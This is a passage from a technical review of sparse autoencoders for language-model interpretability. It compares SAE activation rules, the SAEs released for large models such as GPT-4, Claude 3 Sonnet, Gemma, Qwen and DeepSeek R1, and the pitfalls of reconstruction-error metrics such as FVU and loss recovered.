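The ReLU causes a related problem, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate with a toy model. Suppose the encoder computes 5 when a feature is present and 1 when it is absent, because other features interfere. A ReLU lets the 1 through, so the SAE uses one of its active features on something that isn't there. Training can remove this false positive by subtracting 1 from the encoder's output, but that also reduces the true 5 to 4. A separate threshold, at 2 for example, would remove the 1 and leave the 5 unchanged.

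Shrinkage explains only part of the ReLU's disadvantage. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active features, then searched for the coefficients that gave the lowest error. This raised the coefficients of ReLU SAEs on average, but not those of TopK SAEs. The correction closed only part of the gap between them, which suggests that an L1 penalty also leads to worse feature directions or a worse choice of features.

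Gated SAEs split the encoder into two paths. One decides whether a feature is active, and the other estimates its coefficient. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer shrinks the coefficients. Because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, an additional loss trains the first path's values, before they are thresholded, to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. This increases the compute per training step by up to 50%. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) therefore compares Gated SAEs with ReLU SAEs that have 50% larger dictionaries. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features for comparable fidelity.

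TopK avoids shrinkage because it needs no penalty. Gao and colleagues found it better than ReLU and about as good as Gated SAEs in tests with 32,768 features on GPT-2 and GPT-4-type models. At 128 active features, its advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. However, a TopK SAE adapts to the value of $k$ used in training, and its reconstruction gets worse if a user later allows many more active features. Each point on a TopK curve therefore normally needs its own training run.

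JumpReLU thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in one usually leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. But the loss averaged over many tokens does change smoothly, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate its slope from tokens on which the encoder's output falls in a narrow window around the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the loss when the features it would switch off reduce the error by less than the penalty $\lambda$. On Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 features, JumpReLU had lower error than Gated SAEs at every level of sparsity and matched or slightly beat TopK.

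**BatchTopK** addresses a different limitation of TopK, which uses the same number of features for easy and hard tokens. It keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so only the average number of features per token has to equal $k$. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces this selection across the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their SAE used one feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It beat TopK on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU in both models, but in Gemma 2 2B its delta loss was lower than JumpReLU's only at $k = 16$, not at 32 or 64.

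**Matryoshka SAEs** train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation using only its own features (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). This pushes general features into the smallest dictionary and specific ones into the larger ones. The extra requirements can't lower the best error the full dictionary could reach, so the benefit has to come from the quality of the features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs tend to be the best or close to it at isolating and removing particular concepts, though they take somewhat more compute to train.

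Replacing the ReLU and L1 penalty greatly reduced error at similar sparsity, but little further gain of this kind seems to remain. In *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a ReLU SAE with an L0 of 31 explains 84% of the variance in Pythia-160M, while a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 32 explains 92%, halving the unexplained variance. The comparison is rough because the dictionaries may differ in size. Error differs much less among the newer methods. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measured error outside the dominant direction of GPT-2's activations. It was 0.14 for TopK at an L0 of 64, 0.14 and 0.16 for two versions of JumpReLU at 65 and 57, and 0.16 for Gated SAEs at 57. Part of the remaining difference comes from the unequal L0.

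Halving L0 at the same error halves the number of exact node tests and cuts the number of edges to a quarter. This gain is useful but small compared with the 16-fold range of $k$ in the GPT-4 table, and the comparisons since 2024 give no sign that a better rule would halve L0 again.

The older L1 penalty also had an advantage that error curves don't measure. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds, and ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. With L1, 95–100% of the 50 most important features had a close match in another run. With TopK on GPT-2, only about 6% did. An investigator who uses such a ranking to localise a behaviour could get a different list from each SAE, even though all the SAEs have the same L0 and error.

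Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK raised the figure for GPT-2 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in L0 or error. But the fix looks fragile, because a penalty of the same strength switched off nearly every feature in another set of GPT-2 runs with slightly different training settings.

### Smaller sweeps from 2026

Delisle and Tan also varied dictionary size and $k$ separately on GPT-2. They started from 3,072 features with 64 active, which left 14.9% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Doubling the dictionary reduced this to 13.1%, while doubling $k$ instead reduced it to 11.3%. Halving $k$ raised it to 18.3%. Doubling $k$ from 64 to 128 therefore cut the error by 24% on GPT-2, a larger reduction than the 10% given by the formula for the much larger GPT-4 at 131,072 features.

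More training data does not seem to be the main way to reduce these errors. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from three models of up to 8 billion parameters, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens but the same number of training steps. With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the 500-million-token result, and even 5 million left only a modest gap. Their measure, like that of Bricken and colleagues, uses deletion of the activation as its baseline. This baseline is lenient, and Gao and colleagues warn that even poor reconstructions of the residual stream score well against it. Learning the same features as the 500-million-token SAE took much more data. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of features closely matched one of that SAE's features with 5 million tokens,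 and 29% did with 50 million.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, reduced the storage a dictionary needs rather than its L0. In an Expander SAE, each feature's direction has only a few non-zero entries, in positions fixed at random before training. With 7 such entries per feature in Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, the decoder had 293 times fewer learned values than an ordinary one, and the SAE kept 84% of the ordinary SAE's score for preserving the model's predictions. Results improved smoothly with more entries. This method could make very large dictionaries practical to store, which matters because a larger dictionary is the main alternative to more active features. However, restricting the entries adds error at equal $k$ and does not reduce the number of tests.

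Mendoza-Smith's experiments also show that some of the error comes from the encoder, not the dictionary. An SAE's encoder picks all its features in one step. Orthogonal matching pursuit is slower because it adds one feature at a time, always the one that best fits the remaining error, and recomputes all the coefficients after each addition. With the same dictionary and the same $k$, it gave a better reconstruction. Published curves therefore overstate the lowest error possible at a given L0, and researchers willing to use more compute on encoding could reach the same error with somewhat fewer features.

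Sparse dictionaries can also describe a model's weights. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted them to the unembedding matrix at 32 points during training. This matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. In four models with between 160 million and 7 billion parameters, the dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance, and each token's row of the matrix used 1.2% to 2.3% of the features on average. These results don't belong on the same curve as the others because they describe weights rather than activations.

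### From small models to the frontier

Gao and colleagues tested how the curve changes with the size of the language model by training SAEs with $k = 32$ on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture. The smallest had used roughly a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. This result is the most relevant to the 2024 question, and it is unfavourable because keeping both sparsity and error constant gets harder as models grow.

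Delisle and Tan provide a similar comparison for open models, using SAEs that all have 64 active features and a dictionary four times as wide as the residual stream. The ordinary FVU can be misleading here because of massive activations, which are extremely large values that occur in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. They can put almost all of the variance in a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction nearly perfectly, so the FVU is very low even if the SAE reconstructs the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction holds 99.89% of the variance and the SAE misses 33% of the remaining 0.11%, which gives an FVU of only 0.0004. The table therefore includes the error outside this direction.

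| Model | Width of residual stream | FVU | FVU outside dominant direction | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.020 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.010 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.009 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.013 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0.004 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 0.047 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 0.067 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
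| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3,584 | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The rescaling that Gao and colleagues used removes most of this distortion. For one of their GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the ordinary FVU on raw activations, but 1.03 times on rescaled ones. The errors in the GPT-4 table are therefore more comparable to the fourth column here than to the third.

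In the Pythia family, that error rises from 0.11 to 0.28 as the model grows a hundredfold, even though the dictionary grows along with the residual stream. In GPT-2, each doubling of $k$ cut the error by 19% to 24%. If the same rate held in Pythia-6.9B, matching the error of Pythia-70M would take an L0 of roughly 700 to 1,400 active features per token, which is 10 to 22 times as many, although the residual stream is only 8 times as wide. L0 would then grow about in proportion to width, or slightly faster, and by the cost argument, exact testing of every active feature would keep no more than a constant advantage over testing neurons.

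That estimate is probably too pessimistic. It extrapolates a rate measured in a small model, between 32 and 128 active features, far beyond that range. It also assumes dictionaries of at most 16,384 features, although larger ones would allow a lower L0. Delisle and Tan trained on only 5 million tokens, which may hurt the larger models more. A larger model also may not need the same FVU. Pythia-1.4B has twice the FVU of Pythia-70M but a lower delta loss, and Gemma-2-9B has about the lowest delta loss in the table with an FVU of 0.22.

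Small models have predicted the general shape of the curve and large differences between activation rules fairly well. For example, TopK beats a ReLU with an L1 penalty in both GPT-2 and GPT-4. They predict small differences less reliably, since the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU on delta loss changed even between GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. They are least useful for estimating the L0 that a much larger model requires at a fixed error, which the cost argument depends on. Both comparisons across model sizes held the number of active features constant, at 32 and at 64, so they show that error grows with the model, but not how many more active features would bring it back down.

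## What sparse autoencoders on the largest models have achieved

Sweeps on small models give only indirect evidence of the L0 a frontier model needs at a given error. The SAEs that developers have trained on large models since 2024 give more direct evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Each team reports different quantities, and many of the published L0 values are settings that the trainers picked in advance.

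### GPT-4

Apart from the sweep behind their formula, Gao and colleagues trained one much larger SAE on GPT-4, with 16 million features. They trained it on 40 billion tokens, using residual stream activations from the same depth, five-sixths of the way through the model.

Many features in a dictionary this large tend to die, and a feature is counted as dead if it stays at zero for 10 million tokens. Dead features use memory and compute but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. When Gao and colleagues took no precautions in tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of features died. They reduced this by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature first responds to the same direction it adds to the reconstruction, and by adding a small loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. In the GPT-4 SAE, only 7% of features were dead.

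To measure the effect of reconstruction error, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the sparse autoencoder's output. This increased GPT-4's prediction loss to a level that a model would need only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to reach.

A rough conversion into delta loss is possible with the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for models with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens:

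$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The Chinchilla scaling law predicts a loss of 1.94 for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With a tenth of the compute, and parameters and tokens both cut by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, the predicted loss is 2.04, which is 0.10 higher. This difference should be somewhat smaller for GPT-4 if it used more compute than Chinchilla. The small open models that Delisle and Tan tested had delta losses between 0.08 and 0.24, so the GPT-4 result is not unusually bad. The comparison suggests that a delta loss of 0.1, though numerically small, is a large drop in performance for a frontier model.

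By contrast, the same SAE scores an impressive-looking 98.2% on the lenient measure that uses deletion of the activation as its baseline.

Gao and colleagues do not state this run's number of active features or its FVU in the text, although one plot includes its best checkpoint. Their formula predicts an error of 0.30 with 32 active features and 0.19 with 512. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula describes SAEs trained until the error stops falling, and they did not have enough compute to train the largest one that long. They released code, SAEs for open models and a viewer for the GPT-4 features. They did not disclose GPT-4's size, and they give the compute for training SAEs only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

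The result may also look better than it would be in practice, for two reasons. All the training text came in 64-token pieces, and Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream carries more features with more context. They also judged that many features, especially in GPT-4, were not yet specific enough when they looked at random activations instead of the strongest ones. Both problems would affect an investigator trying to localise behaviour in a long transcript.

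### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 0.35).

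These L0 values were measured, unlike many of those for other large models, because the SAEs used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which don't fix L0 before training. Templeton and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the grounds that low values of the resulting loss tended to go with interpretable features, but they had little confidence that their choice was the best one.

However, the bounds are loose, and the same pair covers three SAEs whose sizes differ by a factor of 32, so it doesn't show how much the larger dictionaries helped. Templeton and colleagues found that the training loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, but that loss combines reconstruction error with the L1 penalty, and one can't recover either part from the total.

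The dictionaries also had fewer live features than their sizes suggest. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had roughly 12 million live features out of 34 million, fewer than the GPT-4 SAE, whose dictionary was half the size. From the smallest SAE to the largest, the total number of features grew 32-fold, but the number of live features grew only about 11-fold.

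Better training methods could probably reduce these L0 values. If Gated SAEs roughly halved L0 here, as they did in smaller models, fewer than 150 active features would give the same reconstruction error.

An SAE can find useful features even when it leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs only on text, yet found features that respond to the same concept in several languages and in images. They could also steer the model by changing a feature's strength, with effects that matched the feature's interpretation. But rarer concepts generally had their own features only in larger dictionaries, and even the dictionary of 34 million features was incomplete. Some of the unexplained variance may therefore come from rare concepts, which could matter a great deal on the few prompts where they appear.

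Anthropic withheld more than OpenAI did in some respects, citing safety and competitive reasons. It did not report the model's size, left the units off some plots and used a simplified tokenizer in the publication. Without knowing the residual stream's width, readers can't tell what fraction of it an L0 of 300 represents.

### The Gemma suites

A single SAE can show what one layer represents, but finding the causes of a behaviour usually requires features from throughout the model. The open releases are more useful for this. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and on selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to 1 million features. The researchers varied the sparsity penalty and measured the resulting L0, so each SAE is one point on a measured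 curve of sparsity against reconstruction error.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) extended this to Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer, with 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target L0 of 10 or 100. At four depths in each model, they also trained SAEs with other dictionary sizes, up to 1 million features on the residual stream, and with target L0s of 10, 50 and 150. They used the same L0 targets for all five models.

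They reached these targets by replacing the usual penalty on the number of active features with a quadratic one:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\,\bigl(\|f\|_0 - L_0^{*}\bigr)^2$$

Here $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active features and $L_0^{*}$ is the target. With a target of 100, an SAE that uses 80 features receives the same penalty as one that uses 120. Training therefore pushes L0 up as well as down, so an L0 near 100 in the finished SAE is not evidence that the model needed 100 features. A second penalty discourages features that are active too often. McDougall and colleagues could eliminate every feature active on more than 10% of tokens by using an aggressive version of this penalty.

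Gemma Scope 2 reports FVU and delta loss on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The comparison between the three sites matched the first Gemma Scope, with the highest delta loss on the residual stream. The paper shows the tradeoff in plots instead of numbers, and the main plot is for the 1-billion-parameter model. In that model, a higher L0 and a wider dictionary both improved reconstruction without much effect on automated interpretability scores, which measure how well another model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. The main advantage of a very low L0, at least in the range covered, is therefore that it leaves fewer nodes to test.

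### The Qwen suites

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes TopK SAEs for the residual stream of every layer in seven models, with $k$ set to 50 or 100. The largest dense model has 27 billion parameters and 64 layers, and its dictionaries have 80,000 features, or 16 times the width of the residual stream.

Two of the models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the many MLP blocks in a layer. They have 30 and 35 billion parameters, but their residual streams have only 2,048 dimensions, the same as in the suite's 1.7-billion-parameter model. An SAE on the residual stream reconstructs 2,048 numbers in either case, although the larger models' activations may contain more information. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model's activations are to reconstruct, and comparisons of L0 across sizes can be misleading if they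 mix dense models with mixtures of experts. The mixture-of-experts SAEs use either $k = 50$ with 32,000 features or $k = 100$ with 128,000, so comparing the two settings doesn't separate the effect of $k$ from that of the number of features.

*Qwen-Scope* reports no reconstruction error or delta loss in its description of training. Almost all the SAEs had a negligible number of dead features, and they were good enough for some practical uses. In one example, the Qwen team found a Chinese-language feature that was highly active when a model mixed Chinese into an English answer, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. One successful intervention is only weak evidence of how much of the activation the other features capture.

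He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured error, but on smaller models. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models (versions trained to follow requests) with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, at target L0 values of 80 and 160. Their evaluation covers the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models. In the smallest model, doubling the target L0 barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

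This differs from Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 sweep, where doubling the number of active features removed about a quarter of the error. He et al. averaged over all layers and plotted the results against the target L0, so one possible explanation is that the SAEs' actual L0 differed from the target. If their result is right, FVU is a poor guide to the L0 that a large model needs, because the extra features improve the predictions without reconstructing much more of the activation.

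A wider dictionary did not always help. On attention outputs, SAEs with 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less reliably than SAEs with 16,000 at the same target L0. He et al. suggest that the larger dictionary splits stable features into narrower, less consistent ones. Error also depended strongly on depth. On the residual stream and MLP outputs, the SAEs preserved predictions well in the first two layers, much less well in the layers just after, and then gradually better with depth.

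### Models with 70 billion parameters or more

The interpretability company Goodfire has trained SAEs on some of the largest open models. Its *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes an SAE with an L0 of 91 on layer 19 of the 8-billion-parameter model and one with an L0 of 121 on layer 50 of the 70-billion-parameter model.

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* introduces two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, an open mixture-of-experts reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. One SAE is for general reasoning and the other is for mathematics, according to the model card, Goodfire's *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. The mathematics SAE's configuration file, in Goodfire's *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37* repository, sets $k$ to 128 and makes the dictionary four times as wide as the 7,168-dimensional activation, which gives 28,672 features.

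The dictionary is small for such a large model, more than 500 times smaller than the one for GPT-4. The announcement gives no reconstruction error or delta loss. If R1 behaved like GPT-4, the formula of Gao and colleagues would give a reconstruction error of about 0.40 with 128 active features. This estimate is very uncertain because the SAE covers a different layer of a different model and was trained on a narrower range of text.

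Even so, the SAEs contain recognisable features, including ones for backtracking, in which the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Goodfire also found tokens with unusually large activations near the end of the stock phrase that opens most of R1's reasoning, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". In other models such tokens normally come at the very start of a response. Massive activations distort FVU, and excluding the first token may not be enough to avoid them in a reasoning model, so FVU measurements should include a check for them throughout the text.

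### Which figures can be compared

The table puts the large-model SAEs side by side, with the smaller Qwen3 suite included for its measurements. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Site | Features | L0 | Error or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (size undisclosed) | Residual stream, five-sixths depth | 16 million | – | Loss of a model with 10% of the pretraining compute |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (size undisclosed) | Residual stream, middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million | Below 300, measured | FVU at most 0.35 |
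| Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | All layers, selected layers for 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | Varied, measured | Plots |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150, target | Plots, mainly for 1B |
| Qwen3.5, 27B dense | Residual stream, all layers | 80,000 | 50 or 100, set | – |
| Qwen3.5, 35B mixture of experts | Residual stream, all layers | 32,000 or 128,000 | 50 or 100, set | – |
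| Qwen3, 1.7B and 4B | All layers, three sites | 16,000 or 65,000 | 80 or 160, target | Plots |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Layer 50 | – | 121 | – |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | Layer 37 | 28,672 | 128, set | – |

Only two rows of the table, both from 2024, give numbers for error or loss, and those numbers measure different things. The GPT-4 figure measures the effect on the model's predictions, while the Claude 3 Sonnet figure measures how well the activation itself is reconstructed. Converting one into the other requires knowing which parts of the activation later layers use.

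Even two FVU values may not be comparable, because research teams treat activations differently. Gao et al. scaled every activation to the same length before computing the error. Templeton et al. and McDougall et al. divided all activations by one constant, so tokens with large activations dominate the error as much as before. The Qwen team removed activations with extremely large norms from the training data. Delisle and Tan compared raw and rescaled GPT-2 activations and showed that such choices can change the FVU a great deal.

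The bound for Claude 3 Sonnet is 0.35, and the GPT-4 formula gives 0.24 for 300 active features out of a million. These figures don't show that Claude 3 Sonnet is harder to reconstruct than GPT-4. Because 0.35 is only an upper bound, there may be no gap. If there is one, it could come from the older ReLU method, the different scaling, or the layer, since Zaher and colleagues found that middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct in Gemma 2.

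The sites also differ in less obvious ways. McDougall and colleagues take the attention output before the last matrix multiplication in the attention layer, and He and colleagues take it afterwards. This may partly explain why their results disagree. In Gemma, reconstructing the attention output harms predictions less than reconstructing the residual stream, but in Qwen3 it harms them more.

Finally, the results depend on the text used. Gao and colleagues used 64-token sequences, while the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 evaluations used 1,024-token sequences, which are probably harder to reconstruct. The SAEs from He and colleagues were trained and tested on educational web pages, even though the underlying models are tuned for conversation. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned the SAEs for their instruction-tuned models on those models' own responses, which are closer to the text an investigator would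 want to study.

### Whether L0 rises with model size

The published L0 values mostly reflect the trainers' choices. The Gemma 3 SAEs have the same L0 targets at 270 million and 27 billion parameters, and Qwen-Scope uses 50 and 100 for all its models from 1.7 billion parameters up. Small models sometimes have a higher L0 than large ones. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), the SAEs on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters have 192 active features. That is 50% more than the mathematics SAE on R1, a model over a thousand times larger than the smaller Qwen3 model. The researchers trained the Qwen3 SAEs with their software's default sparsity settings.

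Trainers have some reasons for keeping $k$ between about 50 and 200. When Gao and colleagues raised $k$ on GPT-2, single features matched 61 known concepts, such as sentiment, better at first and then worse. The features also became harder to describe by simple patterns of tokens. But removing a feature changed the scores of fewer possible next tokens, and these more specific effects should make localisation easier. At $k = 512$, close to the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream, many features were active most of the time and their effects became less specific. A frontier model has a much wider residual stream, so the same problem might not appear until $k$ is far higher, and the usual range may be based more on experience with small models than on measurements of large ones.

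The best hint that L0 grows with model size comes from the two Llama models, where it rises from 91 to 121 as the residual stream doubles in width from 4,096 to 8,192. That increase of a third is slightly below the 41% expected if L0 grew with the square root of width, and far below proportional growth. The uneven L0 values look more like measured averages than chosen settings. But this is only one pair of models, with no matching reconstruction errors. If the larger SAE leaves more of its activation unexplained, the L0 needed for equal error has risen by more than a third.

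The Gemma 3 suite would allow a much better test, replacing the extrapolation from Pythia with direct measurement up to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs with the same dictionary size and target L0 for five models spanning a hundredfold range of size, and the weights are public. Anyone with enough compute could measure each one's error and delta loss at the same relative depth, then use the SAEs with other L0 targets to estimate the L0 that would hold the loss constant.

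The compute needed for exact testing depends on the number of active features (L0), whether that number was measured or chosen in advance. With 100 active features per token at each of the model's 64 layers, the Qwen3.5-27B SAEs give about 6.6 million active features to test on a 1,024-token prompt. One chip running at 400 trillion operations per second would take about ten days to test them all, or five days with 50 active features per token. If the upper bound of 300 active features from Claude 3 Sonnet held at every layer of a model with Chinchilla's shape, a prompt of the same length would require at most 25 million tests, about a hundred times fewer than the 2.7 billion for neurons. This reduction is larger than the factor of 20 to 50 that Kramár and colleagues estimated, but the tested features would leave out up to 35% of the variance at each layer.

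## Tests of how much the reconstruction error matters

Whether 35% unexplained variance is acceptable depends on what the missing part does in the model and what the SAE is for. A limit on FVU is a geometric standard, and a limit on delta loss is a behavioural one. Localisation has a narrower standard, which requires the features to carry most of the effect on the one behaviour under study. An SAE can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

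### Why a small FVU can hide a large behavioural change

FVU treats an error the same way in every direction, but later layers don't. By the first-order approximation behind AtP, a small error $\delta$ in the activation changes the prediction loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx (\nabla L)^{\top} \delta$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. An error along a direction with a large gradient does a lot of damage, even if activations vary so little in that direction that the error barely affects FVU.

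Suppose that activations vary in only two directions, with a variance of 99 in the first and 1 in the second, and that later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces the first direction perfectly but drops the second has an FVU of 1/100, or 0.01, and removes everything the later layers use. An SAE that reproduces the second perfectly but leaves an error with a variance of 10 in the first has an FVU of 0.10, but its error doesn't affect the later layers.

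Variance can also distort comparisons between models. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a researcher's log of small experiments from February 2026, compares TopK SAEs on two Pythia models. Each SAE had a dictionary 32 times as wide as the residual stream and was trained on 10 million tokens. The table gives the results for a middle layer with 8 active features.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
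|---|---|---|
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131 |
| FVU | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Rise in prediction loss | 66% | 76.5% |

The larger model's squared error is almost four times higher, but its FVU is five times lower because its activations have 18 times the variance. Most of that variance lies in a single direction, much as in the models Delisle and Tan studied. Measures that don't divide by the variance don't show this improvement. For example, the average length of the error relative to the activation rises from 0.51 in the smaller model to 0.58 in the larger one.

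The larger model had a lower FVU but a larger percentage rise in loss at all six values of $k$ from 8 to 256. This is still weak evidence that larger models lose more of their behaviour, because the confidence intervals overlap at $k = 8$ and the larger SAEs had more features to train on the same small number of tokens. When the researcher used 100 million tokens at $k = 32$, loss instead rose less in the larger model (8%) than in the smaller one (10%). The finding about FVU is more secure because it follows from the arithmetic in the table.

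The log also gives a rare estimate of how many active features a larger model needs to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. With a limit of 10%, the middle layer needed about 117 active features in the smaller model and 188 in the larger one, while an early layer needed 62 and 107. These are increases of 61% and 72% for a residual stream twice as wide. With a limit of 15%, the increases were 36% and 38%, close to the 41% expected if the number of features grew with the square root of the width. All these figures come from the 10-million-token SAEs, so undertraining may have inflated them.

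### How the choice of baseline flatters an SAE

Many papers convert delta loss into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{orig}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^{*}$ is its loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation, and $H_0$ is its loss with the activation set to zero. Zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed about the text up to that layer, so $H_0$ is extremely high and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

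Suppose that Chinchilla has its predicted loss of 1.94, and that zeroing the residual stream at one layer raises the loss to 12. The last column of the table gives the training compute that a model with the same loss would need under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, if parameters and training tokens shrink by the same factor.

| Delta loss | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
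|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 30% |
| 0.10 | 99.0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 97.5% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 95.0% | 0.06% |

A small shortfall in recovered loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. With an SAE that recovers 97.5% of the loss, a model predicts about as well as one trained with a hundredth of the compute. The GPT-4 SAE recovered 98.2%, but it still reduced GPT-4 to the level of a model with 10% of its compute.

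The percentage is also misleading when comparing different parts of a model. Deleting one MLP layer in a deep network may do little harm, because the residual stream carries the other layers' outputs past it. If deletion raises the loss by only 0.05, an MLP SAE with a delta loss of 0.01 recovers 80%. The residual stream SAE recovers 97.5%, but its delta loss is 25 times as large.

Delta loss and its compute equivalent avoid the baseline problem, but both are averages over ordinary text, most of which is unrelated to the behaviour an investigator wants to localise.

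### SAE errors compared with random errors

If an SAE's errors were like random noise, later layers might tolerate them fairly well. Wes Gurnee tested this in 2024 on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, he drew a random vector that was as far from the true activation as the SAE's reconstruction was. He replaced the activation with the reconstruction, then with the random vector, and measured how much each changed the model's predictions. He used KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

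The SAE's reconstruction changed the predictions more than the random vector did, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high, depending on the layer. Rescaling the reconstruction to the correct length did not close the gap, so shrinkage did not explain it. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, so errors that build up over many tokens did not explain it either. The gap was much smaller on attention outputs.

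Gurnee called these errors pathological, but he also suspected that random noise might be a poor baseline, and later work supports that suspicion. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that instead used random errors pointing along the difference between two real activations. With that baseline, the gap disappeared. The likely explanation is that a random direction spreads most of the error over dimensions the model hardly uses, while SAE errors fall where activations vary. SAE errors therefore seem about as harmful as other realistic changes of the same size, but a 20% FVU still has a larger effect than the same amount of random noise.

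### Which part of the error persists

The harm might matter less if a larger dictionary could remove it. Engels and colleagues examined this by splitting the error of existing SAEs into two parts. They fitted a matrix $B$ that predicts the SAE's error from the activation itself:

$$x - \hat{x} = Bx + e_{nonlinear}$$

If an SAE lacks some features, its error contains those features' directions, and a linear function of the activation can predict much of this missing content. The remainder, $e_{nonlinear}$, is the error that no such function predicts.

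They applied this to SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of up to 9 billion parameters. The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. It explained less for wider dictionaries, as one would expect if widening them fills in missing features. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error as a function of the dictionary size $W$:

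$$\mathrm{FVU}(W) = 0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear part stayed near 0.122 at every size. Subtracting it from the total gives the linear part.

| Dictionary size | Total FVU | Linear part | Nonlinear part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
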